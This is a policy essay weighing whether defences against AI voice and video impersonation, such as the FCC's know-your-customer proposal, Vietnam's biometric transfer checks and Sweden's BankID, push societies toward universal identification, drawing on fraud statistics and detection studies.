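# Does defending against AI impersonation push societies toward universal identification?

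## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

AI impersonation is the use of artificial intelligence to pass for a specific person, such as a relative or an employer, or simply for a human. One response is to make people prove who they are before they get a phone number, open an account or post a message. Critics argue that this leads step by step to universal identification, a condition in which nearly everyone holds an official identity and can do little without it. They add that universal identification gives governments and companies a means of control that AI makes far more powerful. Their opponents reply that the steps do not follow from one another, or that good design can prevent them.

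A typical case began one morning in May 2026, when Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she couldn't find her daughter at the grocery store where the kidnappers were supposed to release her, Del Mastro phoned her and learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports this case and adds that a researcher on voice and persuasion recommends that relatives agree on a code word only they know.

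The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, is considering a different remedy. On April 30, 2026, it voted to seek public comment on stricter "know your customer" rules for phone companies (FCC, 2026). The main questions in the draft for that vote, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), are whether phone companies should have to obtain a name, a physical address, a government ID number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer, whether they should keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, and whether prepaid phones should follow the same rules. The commission expects such rules to deter some scammers and help investigators find the rest. Its reasoning starts from the anonymity of calls and texts, and would apply equally to a scammer who used no AI. According to a law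 firm's summary, DWT's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), the commission also asks in the adopted notice whether to shield phone companies that use AI effectively to check customers. No final rule appears to have followed. The commission's November 19 vote, described in Phillips's *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026), concerned Chinese telecom firms' direct access to US phone numbers.

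The code word lets a mother check that the voice belongs to her daughter without putting anyone's name on file. The ID requirement would mainly put the caller's name in a company's files, where the police could look for it afterwards. It would do little for the mother during the call unless the same records were also used for the caller names that appear on handsets, a connection the FCC asks about.

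### Four kinds of proof

Identification means establishing which legal person someone is. Banks do this when a customer opens an account. American rules require them to collect and verify the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The FCC uses these rules as its model.

Authentication means checking that someone is the same party as before, or holds a given key or account, whether or not anyone knows their name. Typing a password to read email is authentication. The US standards agency NIST defines it in its *Glossary* as proving "possession and control" of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. In its current digital identity guidelines, from July 2025 (NIST (2025)), NIST grades confidence in a person's real identity and the strength of the login on separate scales, so an account can have a strong login even if its owner is unknown.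 NIST accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service doesn't need to know who someone really is.

The family code word is also a form of authentication, and until recently so was a familiar voice. Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother targeted in an earlier fake kidnapping, told the US Senate that the sound of a loved one's voice "is often never authenticated", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI kidnapping scam targets Arizona mother*. Strictly speaking, people did authenticate the speaker by hearing the voice, but they didn't notice they were doing it.

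Proof of an attribute establishes one fact about a person without revealing others. A cashier selling wine needs to know only that the buyer is old enough, but a driving licence also shows the buyer's name and address. NIST gives the example of stating that someone is "older than 18" instead of giving their birthday. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, lists this kind of proof as one advantage of digital cards over physical ones.

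Proof of personhood establishes only that a human being is present. An everyday example is the distorted-letter puzzle that a website makes visitors solve before letting them in. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) observe in *Personhood credentials* that checks of faces and documents often identify the person behind an account when the service needs to know only that there is one. They propose a personhood credential, which would show that its holder is a real person without showing which person. Each issuer (the body that checks people and hands out the credentials) would give a person only one credential.

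A single ID card often does several of these jobs at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Few people would dispute that a website may sometimes need to know a visitor's age, or that the visitor is human. The claim that it needs the visitor's name is much larger and requires a separate argument.

### Particular people and fake people

Targeted impersonation means passing for one particular person. The call to Del Mastro is an example. Another is a 2024 video call in which, Arshad reports, fraudsters posed as a company's chief financial officer and talked a finance worker in Hong Kong into paying out about $25.6 million. Fake persons are automated accounts, often in large numbers, that pass for human beings without imitating anyone in particular. Their operators use them to make an opinion look popular, or to come back under a new name each time a site bans them.

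A victim of targeted impersonation usually has some tie to the real person that she can use to check the caller's identity, by asking for a code word or by hanging up and calling the number she already has. Proof of personhood would have done little to help Del Mastro, since the man giving her orders was presumably human. A forum's operators, by contrast, have never met their new members and share no secret with them. To guard against fake persons, they need a way to stop one human being from opening a thousand accounts. A legal name would serve that purpose, but so would any token that people cannot easily collect in bulk.

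Identification has some bearing on both problems, which is probably part of its appeal to legislators who would prefer to address them with a single law.

### Measuring universal identification

Universal identification is a matter of degree, measured by how many people hold the identity, how many activities require it, how hard it is to refuse, and who can trace an act to a name. When the law lets people refuse but ordinary life without the identity is impractical, the result is de facto compulsion. The parties that might trace an act are the issuer, the relying party (the site, bank or office that asks for a credential and checks it), and any authority that can demand records from either.

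The table scores three familiar examples, where "high" means close to universal identification. The scores are rough judgements. The last row assumes a country that requires everyone to register phone numbers under a legal name.

| | People who hold it | Activities that require it | Difficulty of refusing | Who can trace an act to a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Medium: many people never get one | Low: mainly crossing borders | Low for anyone who stays at home | High, but only for the few acts it covers: officials read the name at each use |
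| Bank card | High in rich countries | Medium: many purchases, especially online | Medium: cash still works in many shops | High: the bank, and authorities that can demand its records |
| Nickname on a registered phone number | High: nearly everyone with a phone can have one | Medium to high: many online services want a number | High where those services matter | Low for other users; high for an authority that can question both the site and the phone company |

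The passport is the most formal of the three documents but the furthest from universal identification. The nickname comes closest, even though it looks anonymous. Strangers who read a post see only the nickname, but an official with access to the records can trace the post to the number, and the number to the name.

In the United States, that path can still end at the phone company. *FCC Wants to Kill Burner Phones* (Cox, 2026) describes burner phones as "not explicitly linked to your identity at the point of purchase." A nickname used on such a phone can be traced to a number, but perhaps no further. The FCC's proposal would link these phones to their buyers without creating a new identity card or adding to the list of activities that require a phone. A country can thus move much closer to universal identification on one measure while the other three hardly change.

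### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI makes the old signs of identity unreliable, and the resulting harm is large.
2. Stopping that harm requires tying acts to identified people.
3. Identification that begins as optional becomes compulsory across most of life.
4. Societies seldom undo it.
5. The resulting systems make AI surveillance and control easier, and those who hold them will use them for that.

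Premise 1 would be false if people or software could still reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. It would also be false if the losses were small, or if swindlers, who posed as relatives long before they could clone a voice, would have caused about the same losses without AI.

An inexpensive defence that works without names would refute premise 2, at least for the kind of impersonation it stops. The code word might do this for targeted impersonation, and the personhood credential for fake persons. Evidence that impersonation does not fall where everyone has registered would weaken the argument differently, by removing the reason for identifying people.

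Many who fear the conclusion already reject premise 2. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, told Cox that most scammers would have no trouble faking documents. Liu and Quintin (2026), in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, predict that the plan will fail to stop unwanted calls. Their doubts are consistent with their fear, because a legislature can demand identification for a bad reason even if identification is unnecessary, and the later premises would still apply. The argument can therefore survive the refutation of premise 2 if that premise is weakened to say that governments will believe identification is necessary, or find it convenient to say so.

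Premise 3 claims a tendency, so one example can neither prove nor refute it. Evidence against it would be a series of identity systems that most people joined and that anyone could still decline without much trouble many years later. The premise relies on function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond its original ones. Premise 4 relies on a ratchet, a process in which each crisis or new use extends a power and the extension outlasts its cause. Enough lasting repeals would refute Premise 4, though a repeal that leaves the database in place should count for only half.

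Premise 5 makes two claims, one about capacity and one about use. The claim about capacity fails if AI can track people just as well by their faces, phones and purchases, because an official identity would then add little. The claim about use is harder to refute because it doesn't say when the abuse would happen. A government that has not abused its identity system for thirty years may still do so later. The fairest test is probably how governments that already have such systems have behaved, and what stopped those that didn't abuse them.

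The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). That is the chance of reaching universal identification and control by this route. Countries might also get there through age checks, welfare or immigration control, with AI fraud playing no part. A one-in-three chance of such an outcome would still be alarming, so critics don't need to claim certainty.

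### Who accepts the conclusion and who rejects it

Digital rights groups are the argument's main advocates, though few of them state every step. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that civil libertarians had for decades looked abroad at authoritarian countries with compulsory phone registration: "We never thought that would happen here." Sixteen groups oppose the FCC plan on privacy grounds, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026). The privacy advocate Jameson Lopp takes the argument furthest. His *A Call to Action* (2026) moves from scam calls to identity databases, then to new uses of the databases, and finally to governments that silence speakers once they can identify them. Lopp can cite the FCC itself on new uses, since it asks whether the records might also help in cases of espionage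 and influence operations.

Some researchers share the fear without opposing identity systems in principle. Diehm and Royer (2026) argue in *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* that digital identity makes societies brittle and gives states a weapon, but also call the need for trustworthy digital identity "more pressing than ever".

People who build identity systems tend to treat surveillance as a risk to manage. Woodruff and colleagues list it alongside fraud and data breaches, and give product reviewers 22 factors to weigh, each with a safer and a riskier option. They accept that a review may lead to cancelling the product. Development bodies, by contrast, treat legal identity as a right, and see the people in danger as those who have no papers and so cannot open an account or claim a benefit. The United Nations' development goals call for legal identity for all by 2030. That would mean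 a perfect score on the first of the four measures, which the people who set the goal would consider an achievement.

Many cryptographers think the dilemma between impersonation and identification is avoidable. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions under pressure may build systems that link a person's legal identity to a complete record of what they do online. But they limit this warning to a world "lacking better alternatives", and they think cryptography can supply such an alternative.

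## How AI impersonation works and how much harm it does

The argument's first premise is that AI has made the old signs of identity unreliable and that the resulting harm is large. The evidence about unreliability is much better than the evidence about harm. Many psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people recognise fakes, but estimates of the harm have to rely on crime statistics, and the FBI published its first count of losses involving AI only in 2026.

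### Voices

A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling, because few people could imitate one. Voice-cloning software takes a short recording of someone and reads out any text in a similar voice. One commercial service costs as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). In January 2024, a magician used that service to make a fake recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. He earned $150 for the recording, which reached an estimated tens of thousands of voters by phone.

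Barrington and colleagues used one service to clone 220 voices and tested 604 listeners in two groups. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80 percent of the time but rarely confused two real people with similar voices. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They identified 61 percent of the clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also mistook a third of the real voices for fakes, and at that rate, someone who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would hang up on a third of genuine callers.

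*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger experiment from November 2026, suggests that a voice is weak evidence of identity even without AI. In it, 1,290 listeners heard recordings of 100 public figures and judged a clone to be the same person as its source 59 percent of the time. They matched two real recordings of one person only 69 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when both clips came from a single recording. People sound different from one day to the next, so a clone that is slightly off doesn't stand out much.

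Other results vary widely. Many studies find that people judge cloned voices correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) found 62 percent accuracy for audio, but from only eight measurements. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged the audio of scam calls correctly 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. That result deserves little weight because the study had only 22 participants.

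Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas a scammer who fakes a kidnapping imitates someone the victim loves. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that clones may be less convincing to listeners who know the speaker well. However, in one experiment, students who heard clones of their own professor recognised them as fakes only 37 percent of the time. Students know a professor's voice much less well than a mother knows her daughter's, so it remains uncertain how well clones fool close relatives, which is the case that frightens people most.

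### Faces and video calls

People who doubted a caller's identity on the phone used to be able to check it by video call, but software can now put one person's face on another's or make a face move to match invented speech. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), about 195 people judged whether recorded videos were real. They were right 76 percent of the time overall and 72 percent on deepfakes, and they felt as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos.

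Such averages depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which accuracy on video ranged from 58 to 89 percent. In one of them, people caught 71 percent of the "easy" deepfakes and 25 percent of the "very difficult" ones. On still photographs of faces, people did no better than chance in several studies and reached 60 to 65 percent in others. The older figures probably overstate how well people detect fakes today, because the fakes have improved.

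Software does better, at least on researchers' own test sets. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite accuracies of 80 to 90 percent on video for one common type of detector. But when fakes are rare, even a detector that accurate would mostly flag genuine calls. Suppose one call in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of fake calls and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine ones. It would flag about a hundred of every thousand calls, and only about one of those would be fake. Most detectors also examine a recording afterwards, as Barrington and colleagues point out, so they can't warn someone during a call.

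The $25.6 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong took place in January 2024 at an office of Arup, a British engineering firm. The finance worker first received a message in the chief financial officer's name about a secret transaction, and suspected a scam. The worker dropped that suspicion after joining a video call with convincing fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The worker then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said at the time that the fraudsters had probably prepared the footage in advance from public videos, and that the fake colleagues gave orders but hardly interacted with the worker.

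The fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter in 2026 used only a voice, but the method was similar. A short imitation made the story believable and gave the victim little chance to ask questions. The scammers then demanded payment. In both cases, the victim discovered the deception after reaching the real person or office.

### Documents and writing style

Scammers now use AI to generate identification documents, according to the FBI's account in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A photograph of an identity card is therefore weaker evidence that the sender has the card. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud protection, describe the danger in stronger terms in a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistics of the British banks' trade association. They warn that criminals use deepfakes to open accounts and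 get past selfie checks, and cite BioCatch's own data showing a 62 percent rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions.

These firms profit from alarm, and the banks' figures in the same report give the firms' warning little support. Losses on card accounts that criminals opened in someone else's name, typically with stolen or fake documents, fell from £31.8 million in 2023 to £16.1 million in 2025. The fall suggests that AI forgery hasn't yet overwhelmed the banks, though forgers may have moved to other kinds of account or gone undetected.

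Writing style is a subtler sign. Clumsy English used to give away many fraudulent emails, but language models have largely removed that clue. Imitating a particular person's writing is harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?* by giving a chatbot ten years of one researcher's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with both the researcher and the chatbot, and 13 correctly told them apart. With so few participants, that result is consistent with either guessing or a real ability to tell. The team set the topic of conversation, partly because personal questions, such as what they had given each other for a birthday, would have made the test too easy. Outside the experiment, a suspicious friend could ask such questions, although a chatbot able to search ten years of messages might know the answers.

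### Ordinary web users

Websites have mostly assumed that a visitor who behaves like a person is one. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an estimate that programs produced more than 53 percent of all web traffic in 2025. As of December 2025, humans made 47 percent of the requests for web pages on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries a large part of the web's traffic and sells protection against bots. These figures are a poor measure of impersonation because they count requests, including those from search engines and other programs that don't pretend to be anyone. One chatbot with a dating profile can also do a great deal of harm while producing very little traffic.

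CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to admit only humans, do not reliably keep out AI. Porcelli, who wants to replace them with anonymous tokens, collects the evidence against them. One program passes every challenge of a widely used version, reCAPTCHA v2, with no more attempts than a person needs. A study of seven puzzle-solving services and six AI agents found such defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some newer tests that also check for a realistic series of actions, but solvers that adapt catch up within months. CAPTCHAs were already weak by 2010, however, when spammers could pay people to solve them for as little as a dollar per thousand.

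People can no longer reliably tell humans from machines by talking with them. In a test where each judge chatted with a person and a program and had to say which was human, judges chose GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, 73 percent of the time.

### What the fraud figures count

Americans and others reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. Complaints labelled "AI related" accounted for $893 million of that, or 4.3 percent, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The percentages in the table are calculated from the FBI's totals.

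| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses labelled "AI related" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as fake orders from an employer) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud, including fake emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
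| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related when it refers to AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. It misses everyone who never suspected a cloned voice or a chatbot, and may include people who lost money in an "AI trading" scam that involved no AI. The FBI notes that total investment losses are far larger than the AI-related part and concludes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but there would also be a gap if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

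The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, with another $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation starts from the FBI's data and adjusts for unreported losses. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so they provide no separate evidence of how much AI contributes.

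The crimes that dominate public discussion make up a small part of the AI total. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, the FBI's term for calls in which a supposed relative begs for help. Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the total. Some of it is targeted impersonation that uses deepfakes of celebrities and executives, but scammers also use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with possible victims. In those conversations the scammer poses as a stranger who doesn't exist, so a family code word doesn't help.

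British figures show a similar pattern, although UK Finance sorts losses by type of scam, not by technology. Total fraud losses rose 4 percent in 2025 to £1.28 billion, but losses fell for the scams in which a cloned voice seems most useful. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million. Investment and romance scams reached record highs of £221.5 million and £39.2 million. UK Finance credits the declines to the banks' spending on prevention and to better-informed customers. The banks' tools include warnings during a payment and a check that the name the customer enters matches the account.

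Tang and Groh argue that a bank's voice-recognition system would probably accept a cloned voice as the customer's. Yet fraud losses in British telephone banking fell 53 percent in 2025, to the lowest level on record, and UK Finance still calls voice recognition "an effective prevention tool" for telephone banking. Part of the fall came from fewer people banking by telephone. But if criminals were routinely using cloned voices to empty accounts this way, losses should have risen.

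AI impersonation also causes harm other than financial loss. Fraud totals don't include the fake Biden call or the harm done when people doubt genuine callers.

### Fraud was already rising

Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of 64 and 49 percent. Cheap voice cloning and capable chatbots reached the public only around the end of that period. Annual growth has since ranged from 21 to 33 percent, although the yearly increases have become larger in dollars, and the latest was about $4.3 billion. Even if all the losses labelled "AI related" in 2025 were new and caused by AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase. The true share could be higher, since many losses involving AI don't get the label.

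Some firms that handle payments say fraud is becoming more sophisticated without "changing fundamentally" and is growing roughly in line with the number of payments, according to Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's system for paying through third-party apps. These reports are anecdotal and cover only one part of the market.

Nobody has measured how much of the money lost to AI fraud would have been stolen without AI. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. If a chatbot takes over one worker's conversations and the victim loses the same savings, the loss may count as AI fraud even though AI did not increase it. If the chatbot lets the same gang hold ten times as many conversations, AI may be responsible for most of the losses, but victims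 who didn't notice they were talking to a chatbot will not mention AI to the FBI.

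## Whether identifying people stops impersonation

The second premise is that stopping impersonation requires tying acts to identified people. This is true only if identification works and nothing less intrusive works about as well. Whether those conditions hold depends largely on who identifies themselves to whom.

The table considers five frauds. Its verdicts are judgements from how each fraud works.

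| Fraud | Who would identify themselves, and to whom | Would that have stopped it? | What might stop it without new identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice of a relative | The caller, to a phone company; whoever collects the money, to a bank | Probably not during the call, though it might help the police later | Calling the relative; a family password |
| Fake executive on a video call | Everyone on the call, to the employer | Yes, but the employer already knows its executives | A company login; calling head office |
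| Account opened with forged papers | The applicant, to the bank | Yes, if the bank can detect the forgery | Very little |
| Romance scam | The suitor, to the dating site, which would have to tell the victim | Sometimes; the suitor could borrow a real person's profile or move to another app | Warnings and checks by the victim's bank |
| Thousands of fake accounts | Every user, to the platform | Largely, unless the operator rents accounts from real people | A limit of one account per person, which need not involve names |

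Forged papers are the best case for premise 2, because the bank needs to know the customer's legal identity and the fraudster gives a false one. But banks in most countries already have to identify their customers, so the case supports better checks at banks more than new checks at phone companies or forums. The fake executive case is almost the opposite, because Arup already knew who its finance chief was. Its employee only needed to know whether that person was on the screen, which is a matter of authentication.

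### Victims who pass every check

In many frauds, a scammer persuades the real account holder to send the money, which British banks call authorised push payment (APP) fraud. UK Finance counted £576.4 million of such losses in 2025, 45 percent of all the payment fraud it recorded. A stricter identity check on the senders would only have confirmed that they were who they said they were. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average, so a typical victim passed the bank's checks repeatedly.

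Scammers also need somewhere to receive the money. They often use a money mule, a person who lets them move stolen money through his or her own bank account. The mule's papers are genuine, so even a bank that examines them carefully will find nothing wrong. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded 12,438 mules whose activity the industry disrupted in 2025. An account in a real name gives the police someone to question, but the organiser may be in another country and the money may have left the account within minutes.

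British banks all have the same legal duty to identify their customers, yet some receive far more stolen money than others. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compares banks and payment firms in 2023. Relative to the value of their payments, the firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as those with the lowest. Some of the firms with high rates may have checked new customers carelessly or attracted riskier ones. Even so, the duty to identify every customer did not stop money mules from using accounts to receive a great deal of stolen money.

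### Face checks on transfers in Vietnam

Vietnam offers some of the best evidence that identification can help. Since July 1, 2024, bank customers there have had to pass a biometric check to transfer more than VND10 million (about $400) electronically at once, or more than VND20 million in a day, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Enhancing Confidentiality and Security for Digital Bank Customers* (2024). Customers typically scan their faces, and the bank compares the scan with biometric data from the chip in their national identity card.

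The rule mainly targets mule accounts. Pham Anh Tuan, the central bank's payments director, said it would keep fraudsters from using accounts they had rented, bought or borrowed, according to VietNamNet (2024). A gang that has bought someone's login can no longer make large transfers from the account without a scan of the seller's face. But the rule does not stop a victim who has been tricked into sending money, because she can scan her own face to approve the transfer.

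Viet Nam News' *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign* reports that in August 2024, the number of customers who lost money to scams was about 50 percent below the January to July average, and the number of accounts receiving stolen money was about 72 percent below. VietNamNet puts the August totals at 700 cases and 682 accounts. One month is a short test, and the baseline included July, when the rule already applied. The Investor's *Nationwide banking data 'cleanup' boosts digital payment security* (2025) reports that a year later, cases were 59 percent below their level before the rule, but receiving accounts were only 52 percent below. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the number of receiving accounts had grown by about 70 percent since August 2024, possibly because gangs had found mules who were willing to scan their faces.

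Besides introducing the face check, Vietnam tightened its rules on who may use an account, raised the penalties for misuse and began matching phone numbers to bank accounts, according to Dai Bieu Nhan Dan's *Banking sector accelerates digitalisation, strengthens anti-fraud shield* (2026). A new central-bank system also lets banks share lists of suspicious accounts and warn customers who are about to pay into one. By April 12, 2026, it had warned 3.7 million customers, and customers or banks had stopped 1.2 million transfers worth VND4.17 trillion ($158 million). Those transfers averaged about VND3.5 million, so most must have been under the VND10 million threshold for a face check.

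Estimates of total losses don't show how much the face checks achieved. The Ministry of Public Security put losses from online fraud at over VND8 trillion in 2025, according to VnEconomy (2026). The Saigon Times' *Vietnamese lose VND18.9 trillion to online scams in 2024* (2024) gives a much higher figure for 2024, VND18.9 trillion, but it comes from a survey by the National Cybersecurity Association, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a fall in losses. The association's surveys allow a rough comparison. One respondent in 220 had fallen victim in 2024 and one in 555 in 2025, according to VietNamNet's *Online scam victims less likely to report crimes, survey shows*. These were online surveys of people who chose to answer, though about 60,000 did so each time.

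Fraud in Vietnam probably fell, and the face checks probably helped. But the checks also gave scammers a new pretext. Around the time the rule took effect, criminals posed as bank employees in scams about biometric registration, according to Viet Nam News' *An upheaval called biometric authentication*.

### Registered phone numbers

The FCC's proposal would extend identification from bank accounts to phones. Many countries already require people to show identification to buy a SIM card, but the evidence that this reduces crime is poor. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) that there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Its undated handbook, *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, repeats the point and warns that registration might create an underground market in stolen or falsely registered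 cards.

ENACT (2020), a research project on organised crime in Africa, came to the same view when Tanzania was registering SIM owners' biometric data. It found no evidence of less crime or better law enforcement. It also noted that Tanzanian law did not provide for immediate cancellation of a SIM card when its owner died, so a criminal could keep using a dead person's registration. Criminals can avoid registration more simply by having somebody else buy the card, as the civil liberties group Statewatch points out in *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*.

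A lack of evidence for an effect is weaker than evidence of no effect. These sources also aren't neutral, since operators have to pay for registration and Statewatch campaigns against surveillance. The statements that have dates were made before cheap voice cloning. But the burden of proof should fall on those who want everyone to register, and governments with years of experience of registration had strong reason to publish evidence of any clear success.

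### Scams through BankID

Sweden has had strong electronic identification for years. Millions of Swedes use BankID every day to log in to banks and government sites, pay and sign documents, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden's BankID breached by hacker group as govt prepares e-ID launch* (2026). Scammers have responded by getting victims to use it for them. A caller claims to be from the victim's bank and misleads the victim into signing something with BankID. The signature is genuine, and the system correctly identifies the victim as the signer.

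"Authorisation frauds", the category that includes these calls, grew by 12 percent in Sweden in 2024 while total reported frauds fell slightly, according to preliminary police figures in the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025). Banks rarely compensated the victims. BankID's familiarity may be part of the problem. A user quoted in Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024) calls it "just another step in using a website", where people hardly think about what they are approving. Fortune also describes criminals who used BankID to set up companies with fake payrolls and launder money through them.

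Identification can supply the material for impersonation. *Kartlagda i förväg* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports on a Swedish police analysis of about 5,000 phone frauds in the Stockholm region, which found that the callers often research their victims beforehand and pick out older women in wealthy areas. UK Finance describes criminals who use data from breaches to make a call from "the bank" sound genuine. A leaked register of names, phone numbers and identity documents would be very useful to such callers. Biometric Update reports that hackers claim to have stolen data from the Swedish arm of CGI, a technology contractor, and that someone is selling databases of personal data and electronically signed documents.

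Proceeds from phone fraud in Sweden were about 60 percent lower in 2025 than in 2023. Finance Sweden's *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to the banks' own programme against the fraud, though the banks have an interest in claiming credit. Swedes were already using BankID in 2023, so the existence of strong identification alone can't explain the fall.

### False faces at enrolment

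An identity system is no more reliable than its first check, when the issuer decides who an applicant is. Many issuers and banks now do this remotely, using a picture of a document and a short video of a face. A fraudster who passes this check gets a genuine credential in a false name, and every later check will confirm it.

*Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which deepfake videos got past face recognition more than 80 percent of the time. That figure applies to systems without robust liveness detection, which is meant to check that a live person is in front of the camera, and systems that have it should do better. RANE's *Deepfake Technology Poses Growing Risk to Biometric Identity Verification* describes more than 1,100 attempts to pass an Indonesian financial institution's checks with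 deepfakes, but that count doesn't show how many succeeded. An impersonator did succeed in 2024, when the security-training firm KnowBe4 hired a North Korean hacker. RANE reports that the hacker had used live deepfakes to get through four video interviews and had also passed the company's identity and background checks.

Supporters of official digital identity can use this as an argument for it. If a photograph of a card no longer proves much, a bank has good reason to ask for something a forger can't copy, such as the signed data on the card's chip. Vietnam took roughly this course. By June 2026 it had matched more than 162.9 million individual customers to chip cards or the national identity app, although the central bank was still complaining in August about accounts opened with outdated or falsified documents, according to Viet Nam News' *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb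 financial fraud* (2026).

A credential accepted everywhere makes a single false enrolment more valuable to an impostor. A copied face or fingerprint is also hard to replace, a problem that victims of payment fraud through India's Aadhaar identity system have faced.

### Checks between people who know each other

Deborah Del Mastro and the Arup employee both checked the story only after the money had gone. An earlier call would probably have stopped either fraud without anyone having to register anything. Banks recommend the same precaution. The Swedish lender Nordiska, in *Protect yourself against fraud*, tells customers to hang up, call only the number on the bank's official website, and never sign anything with BankID because someone else asks them to.

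A fake kidnapper will try to keep the victim on the line, which makes it harder to hang up and call the relative's usual number. A family password works during the call, but only if the relatives have agreed on one beforehand and the frightened person remembers to ask for it. The case for both precautions rests on common sense and individual stories, not on trials. Neither helps the victim of a romance scam, since the number she has for her suitor belongs to the person deceiving her.

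### Passkeys and payment delays

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device or in a password manager. The browser will use the key only with the website the user created it for. Someone who lands on a perfect copy of her bank's site therefore has no password to give away, and this protection doesn't require her legal name.

*Ny bankbluff sprids* (Colliander, 2026) describes a campaign against customers of Crédit Agricole, France's largest bank. Scammers emailed customers, telling them to renew the registration of a trusted device, and led them to a copy of the bank's website, where at least 912 people are thought to have entered their details. The scammers then phoned them. A passkey would have protected the login, but it can't stop a caller from persuading a customer to log in and make the transfer herself.

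Payment delays are meant to help that customer. In July 2026, Vietnam's central bank ordered banks to hold large online transfers to new recipients for at least 24 hours, during which the sender can cancel. The default threshold is VND400 million ($15,200), customers can set a different one, and banks have until March 1, 2027, to prepare, according to Viet Nam News' *Cooling-off period asked for large online transfers to curb fraud* (2026). The order came two years after the face checks began, which suggests the central bank does not think the checks are enough.

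A day's delay would be most useful against frauds that depend on panic. Del Mastro's ordeal lasted five hours, and by the next morning she would have known the truth. But her $5,400 was well below Vietnam's default threshold. The Hong Kong transfers were large enough, but a company made them, and the Vietnamese rule covers only individuals. A day's delay would do little against romance and investment scams, because victims often believe the story for months.

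### Making banks pay

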